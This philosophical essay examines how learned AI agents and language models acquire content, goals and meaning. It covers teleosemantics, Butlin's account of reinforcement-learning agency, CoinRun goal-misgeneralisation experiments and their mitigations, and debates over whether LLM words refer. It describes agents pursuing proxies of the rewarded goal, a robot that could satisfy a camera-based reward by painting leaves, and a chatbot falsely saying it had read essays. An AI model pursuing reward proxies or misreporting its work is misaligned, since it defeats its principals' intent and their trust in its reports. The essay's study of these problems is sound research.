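The reliance on history also leads to the best-known objection. Suppose particles in a swamp happened to form an exact replica of a living person. This Swampman would talk sensibly about coffee, but he has no history of selection or learning, so on most teleosemantic theories he isn't thinking about anything. Shea accepts that such a creature has no settled content at first, but adds that it would acquire some as it learned from feedback. *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, an informal exchange between Ramana, Steve and John, considers whether appealing to history misses the point. Ramana argues that evolution explains how a heart came to have a function, whereas he wants to know what about the heart gives it one. An ordinary copy of a trained network differs from Swampman because its weights come from the original's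 training. But a network whose random starting weights happened to match the robot's would care for plants just as well, and its owner would have no reason to treat it differently.

Language models raise a different doubt because their first stage of training rewards only predicting the next word. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports that Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021, for this reason, that their outputs could be meaningful. The task concerns how words relate to each other, so the functions it creates may not involve the world outside the text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière share some of this doubt but point to later training on more specific tasks, and to prompts with a worked example, which set a standard of correctness beyond the next word. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives a reason to worry less about prediction itself: models build internal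 models of what the text is about, such as the state of a board game, because this helps them predict the next word. Whether a model might also borrow meaning from the people whose words it uses is a separate question. A state that tracks root rot could likewise help predict what gardeners write, but it remains unclear whether that state would be about roots or about what people write about them.

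### Fly, food or small dark thing

Teleosemanticists have faced this ambiguity for decades in a simpler case, the frog. In the standard, simplified story, a cell in the frog's eye fires in response to small, dark, moving things, and the frog flicks its tongue at them. Usually it catches a fly, but it will also snap at a pellet on the end of a wire. Firing at the pellet is a mistake if the signal means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

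Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If all the flies in the frog's surroundings are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is, a frog that snaps at flies does exactly as well as one that snaps at small, dark, moving things. Shea replies that selection is a causal process. Frogs survived because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was small and dark, even though those properties reliably occurred together.

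This answers Fodor but leaves some ambiguity, because several properties played a causal part. The fly's darkness set off the cell, and its nutrients fed the frog. Ruth Millikan looks at the mechanism that uses the signal to catch prey. For that mechanism to do its job in the way that helped the frog's ancestors, there had to be frog food, so she takes the signal to mean "frog food". Karen Neander looks at what produces the signal. She argues that the frog's visual system can't detect nutrients and that evolution can't have selected it for a sensitivity it never had, so the signal means "small, dark, moving thing". Shea rules out "small black thing" but finds no reason to prefer the biological category "fly" over "flying nutritious object". He thinks contents this imprecise are appropriate for so simple a system.

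The table applies the three approaches to the robot, assuming that its points depended on the plants' real health and that green leaves activate H.

| Theorist | Frog's signal | Robot's state H | Is the robot wrong about the painted plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | plant that needs no care | yes |
| Neander | small, dark, moving thing | green and leafy thing | no |
| Shea | fly, or flying nutritious object | healthy plant | yes |

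The robot behaves the same way in all three rows. So a state can have the right content, by Millikan's or Shea's standard, and still match the human category very poorly. An owner who learned only that H means "healthy plant" could not conclude that the robot will notice when a plant is dying.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu illustrates an odd consequence of Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the place is free of snorf. But the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. Accepting it for a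 learned agent would mean crediting the agent with a category it cannot apply.

It can also be unclear which link in a chain of causes a representation is about. Light from the fly, the fly itself and the nutrients in the frog's gut all help explain why the reflex survived. In the version of the robot example where the owner checks by camera, care during training led to healthy plants, then to a green image on her screen, a button press and finally a number in the robot's memory. Shea's discussion of animals that learn to choose the larger of two collections suggests how to pick one of these links. He takes number to be what counts because the experimenter gave rewards by number. The owner gives rewards by what she sees on her screen, so by the same reasoning the robot's function would be to produce plants that look healthy on camera, and painting the leaves would fulfil that function. Training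 can fix the owner's category as the content only if the feedback followed that category.

### Functions and goals

The heart has a function, but nobody thinks it has a goal. So having a state that means "healthy plant" may not be enough to give the robot the goal of plant health. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning produces agents with goals and supervised learning does not. In supervised learning, a procedure shows the system an input together with the correct output. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward, and ends up in a new situation that depends partly on its action.

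Butlin starts from Dretske's account of action. Suppose a bird has an internal state that correlates with red pellets, and it learns to peck when in that state partly because of that correlation. For Dretske, this makes the pecking an action. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, meets the same conditions, although it performs a function without pursuing anything. Some pattern inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the output "panda" because of that correlation.

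What it lacks, according to Butlin, is sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. He contrasts it with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. DQN estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s, which is the total reward it can expect to follow. After each move it corrects the estimate in the direction of

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, s′ the new situation, a′ the best action there, and γ a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose the plant robot learns in this way. It carries a fern to the window, which earns nothing, but it already estimates that watering a fern at the window is worth 1. If γ is 0.9 and its estimate for carrying the fern was 0, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the robot raises its estimate for carrying the fern. Credit passes back from the reward to the steps that made it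 possible. AlexNet's training could never do this, since its answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next.

Butlin defines an agent as a system that produces some of its outputs as a result of learning. The learning must be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and it must serve to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode. A system that has stopped learning still counts, because its outputs still come from such a process. A planner whose programmer supplied its model of the world doesn't count, because it never learned. A system that only has to learn which of several levers gives the most reward generally doesn't count either, because pulling a lever doesn't change the choice it faces next.

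The hardest case for this view is a mimic. Suppose we train one robot by reinforcement, record what it does in every situation, and use supervised learning to make a second robot do the same. Butlin accepts that only the first is an agent. In the mimic's case, he says, the usefulness of the actions explains only where the training data came from. This is reasonable as an account of the behaviour's origin, but it is less helpful to someone who has to live with the robot, because a perfect mimic of a robot that paints leaves will also paint leaves. Real mimics are imperfect, and the difference in training may show in situations that the recordings didn't cover, but then the behaviour in those situations is what matters.

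Language models make the distinction even less clear. Butlin denies that a model trained only to predict text is an agent, because its outputs during training never affected what came next. He holds this even though the model, in use, adds each word to its own input. But he mentions that InstructGPT, an early assistant, also received reinforcement learning. Developers now commonly train their models in both ways. If Butlin is right, such a model acquires goals late and builds them from representations that formed before it had any goals.

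His account also does little to identify an agent's goal. It explains actions by their contribution to reward over an episode, which suggests that the goal is whatever earned the reward. Experiments published the year before show why this answer is incomplete.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and pits, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the monsters and pits, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a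 new setting but appears to use them for something other than what its training rewarded.

The agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so they didn't ignore it completely. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it far more reliably, and larger shares helped more.

"Run to the end" could still mean several things, such as moving right or reaching the wall. The system had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which guided the actor's learning by estimating how much reward was still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was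 highest just before the wall. The actor and critic had been trained with the same coin but had learned different substitutes for it.

A companion experiment closely resembles the frog case. The researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and nothing in this training favoured colour over shape. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

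These were small networks that learned from pixels, and each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics chip. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun result and found that agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it wherever it was. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's successes were probably accidents. Their own method let the agent look at new levels without any reward and form two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. A person then chose between two pictures, one for each hypothesis. After some practice on the new levels, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time.

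In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its substitute call for different behavior. An agent that pursues the substitute can lose at most α on average. Training always stops a little short of the best possible score, and if the shortfall can be α or more, training may produce such an agent. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the substitute until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. Training worked better when it sought out the levels where the agent fell furthest below the best achievable score. The strongest version worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished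 the goals, but it required the exact best achievable score. With an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training in one game. These methods also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, which is doubtful where people haven't yet decided what they want.

Shea doesn't discuss CoinRun, but his theory fairly clearly implies that the original agent's task function was to get the coin. He says that when a monkey reaches for a grape, the arm movement and the grape both contribute to its learning, but only the grape does so directly. In CoinRun, the reward came from touching the coin, so running right contributed only indirectly, like the arm movement. On this view, the agent failed at its task when the coin was moved. Butlin's account suggests the same conclusion, but neither account would have helped anyone predict where the agent would run.

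### Content from interpretation

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system believes and wants whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it, and that no deeper fact could make that interpretation wrong. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the other party is mostly rational and mostly right. This principle also led him to doubt that there could be concepts nobody could translate. Dennett's intentional stance is to treat something as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, which is justified if it lets us predict the thing's behaviour well.

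On this view, an interpreter first makes sense of everything the robot does. H then means "healthy plant" if, on that interpretation, H is the state the robot is in when it takes a plant to be healthy. The robot makes an error when a false belief makes better sense of its behaviour than a different goal. Suppose it skips the painted rubber plant. It may care about health and have been fooled by the paint, or it may care only about green leaves, and both interpretations fit equally well. If it then scratches a leaf and finds paint, the first interpretation is better if it starts treating the roots, and the second is better if it fetches more paint.

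The agent in CoinRun looks like an easy case for this approach. While the coin was at the end, "get the coin" and "go right" explained its behaviour equally well. Once the coin moved, "go right" explained it better, and the permeable wall ruled out "reach the wall". Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in these terms. They ask whether an agent pursuing some goal would be more likely to take the observed path than a device following a fixed rule, and if so, which goals make the path likely. In a small grid world, their formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, and 0.0674 for a path that mostly wandered at random. But the candidate goals were only the squares of the grid, so this did not test the formula on stranger goals.

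Without such a restriction, behaviour determines very little. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe a system entirely by how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They interpret it by supplying an imaginary environment that takes the system's actions, returns inputs, and sometimes produces a success signal that the system can't see. This environment represents both the system's beliefs and its goal. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to produce at least one success in that environment.

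Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, and most have many. If a system's behaviour involves no randomness, there is even an environment in which that behaviour is the only optimal one. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from that behaviour makes success impossible. Even a thermostat can therefore be interpreted as having the goal of behaving exactly as it does, so we can't tell agents from other things merely by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal.

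Because an interpreter attributes beliefs and goals together, a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Perhaps the CoinRun agent wanted to go right. Or perhaps it wanted the coin, but believed that the real coin always lies further to the right and that the one on the screen was decoration. Both explanations fit every run, including those through the permeable wall. Attributed beliefs can depend on the goal in less contrived cases too. Suppose a robot only has to save a fern once, and can't tell whether it has already done so. If it has, which is 90% likely, opening the window would save the fern again. If it hasn't, only watering will help. The robot should water, because if it has already saved the fern, what it does now makes no difference to its goal. An interpreter who infers its beliefs from its actions will conclude that it is certain it hasn't saved the fern yet. McGregor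 and colleagues prove that an interpreter can always update the beliefs attributed to a perfectly rational system as if the system had not yet succeeded.

They also acknowledge that their framework can't rank the permissible interpretations, although Dennett's stance is supposed to be more useful for some systems than for others. Davidson's charity would help rank them. It favors saying that the CoinRun agent wants to go right, because otherwise the agent must be badly wrong about its surroundings and take a coin in plain view for decoration. Simplicity could also help. In the dialogue, John proposes that something has a purpose if the shortest description of it has the form "whatever best achieves this objective". His example is a network trained to play Go, whose weights we could describe most briefly by giving its size, its training objective and some random noise. For CoinRun, however,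 the result depends on whether we describe the agent's behavior or its weights. The shortest description of its behavior is that it goes right, while the shortest description of its weights would mention the coin, because the reward for reaching the coin produced them.

Shea's account and an interpretationist one differ in roughly this way. On Shea's account, the training was for getting the coin, so the agent made an error when it ran past. An interpretationist can describe the agent as trying to move to the right, which predicts its next run if somebody has tested it with the coin in other places. A developer needs both accounts, the first to identify failures that need correcting and the second to anticipate them.

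Neither account shows that the agent had a category of coins. McGregor and colleagues point out that someone can believe there are seven biscuits in a jar without believing that the square of their number is 49, although the two claims are true in exactly the same situations. Their framework can't distinguish such beliefs, or goals that differ in the same way. If two categories pick out the same things in every possible case, the agent's behaviour can't show which one it uses. This ambiguity is harmless to an owner because it never affects a plant. Ambiguity is harmful when the categories differ but training and testing happened not to separate them, as with the yellow line. In that case, the experimenters hadn't decided whether they wanted lines or yellow things, so even a perfect account of the agent's goal could not have shown that it chose wrongly.

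## Does an agent that uses our words share our categories?

When an owner tells her robot to keep the plants healthy, she uses an ordinary word instead of a formula or a designed reward. The robot uses the same word when it reports that the fern is healthy, so they seem to be talking about the same thing. Some philosophers of language think they are, even if the robot knows very little about plants, because what a word refers to depends less on what is in the speaker's head than one might expect.

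### Words that outrun what their users know

This view is called semantic externalism, and Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply it to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They begin with two cases. In the first, ants crawling over sand happen to trace the shape of "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who had never heard of Peano, reads these words in a mistaken article and sends them to a friend. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved this. Luke's one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, yet he still refers to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

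General words work in the same way. Hilary Putnam gave the example of a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech. If she points at an elm and calls it a beech, she has made a mistake, so her word "beech" still refers to beeches. Putnam's explanation is that she defers to experts about which trees the word refers to. He also imagined a Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, the word "water" already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

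A common objection is that language models learn only from strings of symbols, which can't by themselves determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke had only a string of symbols too. The string's history connected it to Peano whether or not Luke knew that history, and the text that models learn from also has such a history.

They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think this depends on whether a model belongs to a linguistic community, which may require an intention. That might be an implicit intention to use words as the community uses them, which even a small child can have. It can't be a rich intention, because Luke intends to talk about whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete but in fact talks about someone else. They leave open whether models have the implicit intention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns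 against treating the condition as trivial, since Putnam himself required speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as other speakers do.

### The case that model outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models don't meet this condition. They reason that an output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

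Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says that a bat is stuck in the window. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though nobody around her could have guessed it. Pronouns raise the same problem. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" doesn't settle who was wearing whose glasses. They then extend the argument to all words, because any mark could have meant any number of things, and something has to connect the speaker to one set of conventions. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but only footwear in Canada.

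The intentions needn't be conscious or easy to put into words. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and her intention consists in one of them explaining what she says.

The second premise rests on how language models work. A program first breaks the text into tokens, often fragments of words, and gives each an identification number. The model represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about caves or cricket, so according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye nothing inside the model can determine which meaning applies. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in it indicates that its vectors stand for words. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it has any intentions, they are about tokens.

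Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept much of externalism but deny that it helps here. Saul Kripke, one of its founders, held that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark does not have this intention. *Making AI Intelligible* offers a proposal that does not require intentions, in which a system's word refers to the main causal source of the information the system received. But a model has a single vector for "Muhammad". If a famous boxer is the main source of the information behind that vector, then on this proposal the model would be talking about the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score.

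Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how people learn things from language models by saying that readers in effect pretend a competent speaker wrote the text, and so give it an "ersatz meaning". If someone asks a model about flying mammals and the answer includes the word "bat", the reader takes it to mean the animal, because that makes the answer relevant and probably true. On this account, the plant owner could still learn from the robot's report that the fern is dry.

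The second premise is the weaker of the two. The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step in the network. As *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* explains, the model then recalculates the vector for each word from the words around it, so "bank" gets a different vector in a sentence about a river than in one about lending money. If that difference affects the output, it looks rather like Sita's two concepts, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. They could reply that the recalculated vector for "bat" represents only a pattern in text and not an animal. But facts about tokens don't settle the old dispute over what gives an internal state its content. Some of today's models, including the one that sorted the milk cartons, also learn from images as well as text.

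Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its writings had the same statistics as English writings, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and give the same answers as one trained on English. They conclude that models respond to statistical stand-ins for meaning. An externalist can accept the thought experiment without accepting that the outputs mean nothing. A person on Earth and a person on Twin Earth could share every belief about the liquid they drink, and their words for it would still refer to different liquids.

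### Meaning that belongs to the language

A year earlier, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod had replied to arguments of this type in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. He separates how mental states get their meaning from how words get theirs. A model might have no meaningful mental states and still produce meaningful words, because a speaker relies on a language that already exists.

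Grindrod uses Gareth Evans's account of names, among other theories. A community has a shared body of information connected with each name, some of which may be false. Producers can add to it because they meet the thing named and can recognise it. Consumers only take in and use the information, but they still refer to the thing named, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of every name they use. Evans thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to settle which of several people with the same name is meant. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that the rest of the conversation could settle who is meant. A plant robot with a camera might even be a producer, at least for the names its owner has given her ferns.

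The other theory is Ruth Millikan's, which extends her functional account of mental content to language. Speakers and hearers keep a word in use because it is useful to both of them. A particular use of the word has its meaning because it descends from those earlier uses, whatever the speaker has in mind at the time. The ants' trail doesn't descend from earlier uses of words, but Grindrod argues that a model's output does, because training has made the model sensitive to what leads people to use them. He says this isn't true of a simple program that picks whichever word most often follows the last one, since it captures so little of why people choose their words. However, many programs are possible between that one and a modern language model, and it's hard to see where in that range the outputs would begin to mean something.

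Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, require even less of the model. They set out the dispute as three claims that can't all be true:

- what chatbots say is meaningful;
- chatbots' utterances can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions;
- chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, because even people's words can mean something other than what they have in mind. They describe a doctor who points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He wants Mary to have it at six. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped at four and it is now five. If the nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

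They add that critics of chatbots assume that the outputs mean something. In 2025 ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of essays it had not retrieved. Anyone who calls that statement false accepts that it meant something.

The doctor's instruction and Sita's bat support different conclusions, since the speaker's intention settles what was said in one case but not in the other. Grindrod is sympathetic to the pluralist view that one utterance can have several meanings, including what the speaker had in mind and what the words mean as a public object. This seems the best way to handle both cases. It also means that models can have the second kind of meaning without the first.

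The dispute matters less for goals than it may seem, because people usually give the system its goal. When the owner says "keep the plants healthy", she has whatever intentions meaning requires, so her sentence means what it normally does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument applies more directly when one model divides up a job and writes instructions for another. On their view, those instructions would have no literal meaning. But the second model could still carry them out exactly as people would want, so an agent can apparently act well on sentences that have no literal meaning in their sense.

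### One word, two contents

Suppose the robot looks at a plastic fern and reports that it is healthy. The report is false by the public meaning of "healthy". But it may have been produced by H, a state that green leaves alone can activate. If H means only "green and leafy", as Karen Neander's theory implies, then H is accurate, and the report differs in content from the state that produced it.

So deference can give the robot's word the right meaning without giving the robot the right category. Similarly, the person who can't tell elms from beeches can make true and false statements about elms, but if someone sends her into a wood to fell the elms, she will probably fell some beeches too. She would do much better if she took a forester along and let him correct her. She can defer to experts about what a word means without doing anything, but to defer in action she has to put down her axe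 when the forester says "beech". Likewise, it is useful to know whether the plant robot changes how it treats the rubber plant after a gardener says the plant is dying.

A word's meaning can also change while the word stays the same. *Making AI Intelligible* gives the example of a program that approves bank loans. Its designers first train it on whether past loans were repaid, so its "yes" means that the loan is safe from default. Then they score it by how much money its mistakes cost. It now makes more mistakes about which borrowers will default, but they cost less, and its "yes" seems to mean that the loan is safe from *costly* default. Finally, they score it by the bank's overall finances. Profits rise, and nobody knows any longer what the program is selecting for.

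Saying that the program looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances explains why it looks for a certain feature in an application, but not which feature it is. A human adviser hired for the same purpose would be holding something back if he gave that answer when the bank asked what he looked for. And if the program could also change how it scores itself, its designers might not even know the purpose.

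### Content that people have no words for

There may be no human word for the feature that the loan program has found. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who wrote *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss this possibility in a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. They use "alien content" to mean content that humans do not have and perhaps can't express.

In one of their examples, people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining program everything they can find, including medical records, weather reports, court rulings and the movements of cars. The program identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of it. The factor could be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name. But it could also be something that doesn't fit into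 categories such as "disease" or "violence". The researchers would at least know that the program was sorting things into those that have the factor and those that don't, and they might learn to do the same from examples.

They would have even less information to work from if the maps came from a program that could redesign its own methods. It might stop using ordinary geometry, mix distances with dates and political relations, and use symbols whose meanings depend on all the other symbols. People might eventually be unable to recognise the result as a map.

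When a program prints "Lucie is high risk", Cappelen and Dever say, it takes a further argument to show that this means Lucie is high risk, because the program might be using human words to express contents of its own. Externalists answer that the words come with their public meaning. Cappelen and Dever accept this as one option but don't think it is compulsory. Human words get their meaning from causal history and deference partly because of how people behave, for example in accepting correction from experts. If people had behaved differently, something else would have fixed what their words meant. An AI's outputs could therefore get their content in some way that human words don't, which would mean the AI had an alien metasemantics. Perhaps what GPT-3 meant by "snow is white" depended on how Common Crawl, the archive that supplied much of its training text, collects pages from the web.

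There has to be some limit on what counts as having meaning. Cappelen and Dever imagine a man who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because that is what a cluster of quartz crystals means for rocks. To rule this out, they ask what contents are for. One suggestion is that causal history fixes what names refer to because people use names to pass on information about distant things that they know only imperfectly. Quartz crystals don't help anyone do anything like that. Cappelen and Dever call this sort of theory a meta-metasemantics, since it explains why one thing and not another fixes meaning. If people and an AI have too little in common at this level, one can look for common ground at the level above, and they see no limit in principle to how far up one might have to go.

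Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, objects that if each level determines the one below, the meaning of a simple word depends on an endless chain of further facts, and many philosophers think such chains are impossible. He prefers one general theory of what gives any expression in any language its meaning, along with narrower theories for particular languages. The general theory covers the narrower ones without making them true, just as a law about all metals covers copper. Eklund also points out that philosophers didn't need AI to show that their theories were too narrow, because the thought experiment of Swampman, an accidental replica of a person, had already shown it. His view is simpler and loses nothing that matters to the plant owner, who still needs to know which of the narrower theories applies to her robot.

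### Bridging and integration

If an AI has a category that people lack, nobody can translate its word for that category. Cappelen and Dever suggest two other ways to deal with such a word.

In bridging, people look among their own contents for one that corresponds to the alien content. The two may only be similar. Gottlob Frege thought that two people rarely attach exactly the same sense to a name, yet they understand each other. Or one content may be part of the other, as when a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows. Where neither relation holds, people can look for a content that serves the same purpose. "Ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, so strictly speaking no statement translates it. But "I am in pain" reports what "ouch" expresses, and someone who had only statements could manage quite well with it.

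In integration, people acquire the alien category, for instance by deferring to the AI. This reverses the earlier question of whether a machine could defer to human experts. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of deferring. Suppose the plant robot flashes a red light at certain plants, and the owner decides to call those plants "gloobish".

- In *semantic deference*, the AI is part of what the word means. "Gloobish" means "having the feature that the robot picks out when its red light flashes".
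- In *metasemantic deference*, the AI only helps to give the word its meaning. If the robot is in fact picking out some property P, then "gloobish" simply means P.

Suppose the robot had been built to flash its light at dusty plants instead. The dusty plants would then have been the gloobish ones on the first reading, but not on the second, where the owner's word stands for P, which has nothing to do with dust.

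Semantic deference is easy but gives people very little. Anyone can stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek without learning what those words mean. Metasemantic deference would bring the category into the language, but Cappelen and Dever aren't sure people can achieve it with an AI. Perhaps deferring to someone involves respecting them and believing they know more, but it may not make sense to respect an AI, and an AI may not know anything. It may also be that deference creates shared meaning only among humans.

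Even if it works, the owner is in the same position as the elm-and-beech speaker. Her word stands for P, but she can't recognise P without looking at the light. She can learn from the robot that her orchid is gloobish, but she can't tell whether she should worry about it, and she can't catch the robot in a mistake.

### Three grades of alienness

The data-mining program and the map-maker differ from human speakers to very different degrees. Eklund sorts the cases Cappelen and Dever describe into three kinds.

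The mildest case involves predicates like "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. Something is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before a certain future time, or if it is blue and nobody has. A language with a simple word for this would be odd, and people might be unable in practice to learn some such words. But "grue" is still a predicate and combines with names just as "green" does, so Eklund doesn't count such a language as alien. In the handout *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024), he calls one language alien relative to another only if it has additional structure, such as new kinds of expression or new ways of combining them.

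A language could also have sentences that aren't built from names and predicates. Agustín Rayo has described one in which a sentence is a string of symbols, all of the same kind, that together pick out a set of possible situations, as coordinates pick out a place on a map. In the most extreme case, nothing in the language has conditions under which it would be true, and the nearest equivalent to a sentence might be a constraint on how probable various things are.

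A sentence's appearance is a poor guide to its meaning or structure. "Mortal senile wise" looks alien, but a language could have a rule that it means that something is mortal, senile and wise. A network might also produce ordinary-looking English with a quite different underlying structure, if people learn language with a specialised faculty and neural networks learn it in a more general way. Eklund presents this as speculation, and notes that a general learning system could also acquire the ordinary structure.

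The grade that Eklund puts aside is the one that should worry people who set goals. Until the chosen time, every observed green thing is also grue, so no example collected by then can show which category a learner has picked up. A robot's category could likewise apply to healthy plants in homes like those where it trained and to green objects everywhere else. This wouldn't require any strange logic, since the robot's sentence "the fern is healthy" would still have a subject and a predicate.

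### Davidson's objection

Donald Davidson's 1974 paper "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" is the best-known attack on the idea of concepts nobody could translate. Davidson argued that we have reason to call some marks or noises a language only if we can interpret them, and his principle of charity requires us to find mostly true beliefs behind them. So if we can translate a good deal of a language, we already share many beliefs with its speakers. Where we still seem to disagree, we can say either that they have a different concept or that they have a different opinion, and nothing forces us to choose one over the other. Davidson concluded that we could not establish that speakers have a conceptual scheme different from ours, whether we can translate a good deal of what they say or none of it.

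The first of Cappelen and Dever's two replies is that translation can fail. People might see that an alien is intelligent and sorts objects into groups, yet find that none of their own categories match those groups. This seems possible, but it concedes a lot to Davidson. Anyone who can tell that the alien is sorting objects has already begun to interpret it, so they can't translate some of its words, but the failure doesn't extend to its whole scheme.

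Cappelen and Dever put more weight on the second reply. Davidson's method works by attributing beliefs and desires, and AI systems may not have any. If they don't, the method's failure doesn't show that they have no content. Davidson could answer that a system without beliefs means nothing by its outputs, so the reply needs another theory of where content comes from, such as one based on causes or functions. For learned agents, there is at least some evidence to which such a theory could be applied, because researchers can examine the network and its training, whereas Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour and its circumstances.

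Davidson later wrote that anyone who doesn't understand predication doesn't understand how any sentence works. This claim would rule out the second of Eklund's three grades. Eklund replies that Davidson seems to have considered only familiar languages, and he doesn't think the 1974 argument supports the claim either. Eklund sees no good reason why alien languages should be impossible, but he doesn't claim that any existing AI uses one.

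In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) finds it easy to imagine that God or advanced extraterrestrials have a language that captures features of reality that human languages miss. This raises a puzzle, because if we can say what those features are, our own language seems to capture them too. Eklund answers that a familiar language can describe an alien structure without being able to present it, that is, without having that structure itself. Similarly, the owner who calls a plant "gloobish" by semantic deference can describe the robot's category but can't sort plants by it.

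Davidson's argument is aimed at schemes that differ as a whole. Even if he is right, the owner's robot could agree with her about nearly everything and still be wrong about ferns. His method would also tend to hide the difference, because an interpreter who assumes that the robot is mostly right will translate its category as "healthy" and treat the plastic fern as an isolated mistake. That is a reasonable way to understand a neighbour, but it would be wiser to test a robot on more plastic ferns before it looks after a thousand gardens.

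### What this means for "harm"

Cappelen and Dever use Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics to apply their ideas to value alignment. The law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. They argue that nobody can give exactly this law to an AI that has no concept of injury or harm. They infer that we must settle whether an AI's contents are alien before we can think about aligning it.

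This argument goes too far, because developers can discover that a system overlooks some kinds of injury, and correct it, without deciding whether its concept of injury is the human one. They do it by checking cases, as an owner can with plastic ferns. But the argument does show that a system's fluent use of the word "harm" doesn't prove that its developers have given it the law they intended.

Cappelen and Dever think the First Law could still be useful even with alien content. They suggest looking among the AI's concepts for one that is suitably related to harm. One could check whether facts about human flourishing help determine what the concept means, and compare its role in the AI with the role that the difference between flourishing and other lives plays for people.

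That would help to find candidates, but a concept could pass this test and still sort new cases badly, as the kimu's "no snorf here" state did. Conversely, a category with an alien origin would work if it picked out all the harmful things and nothing else.
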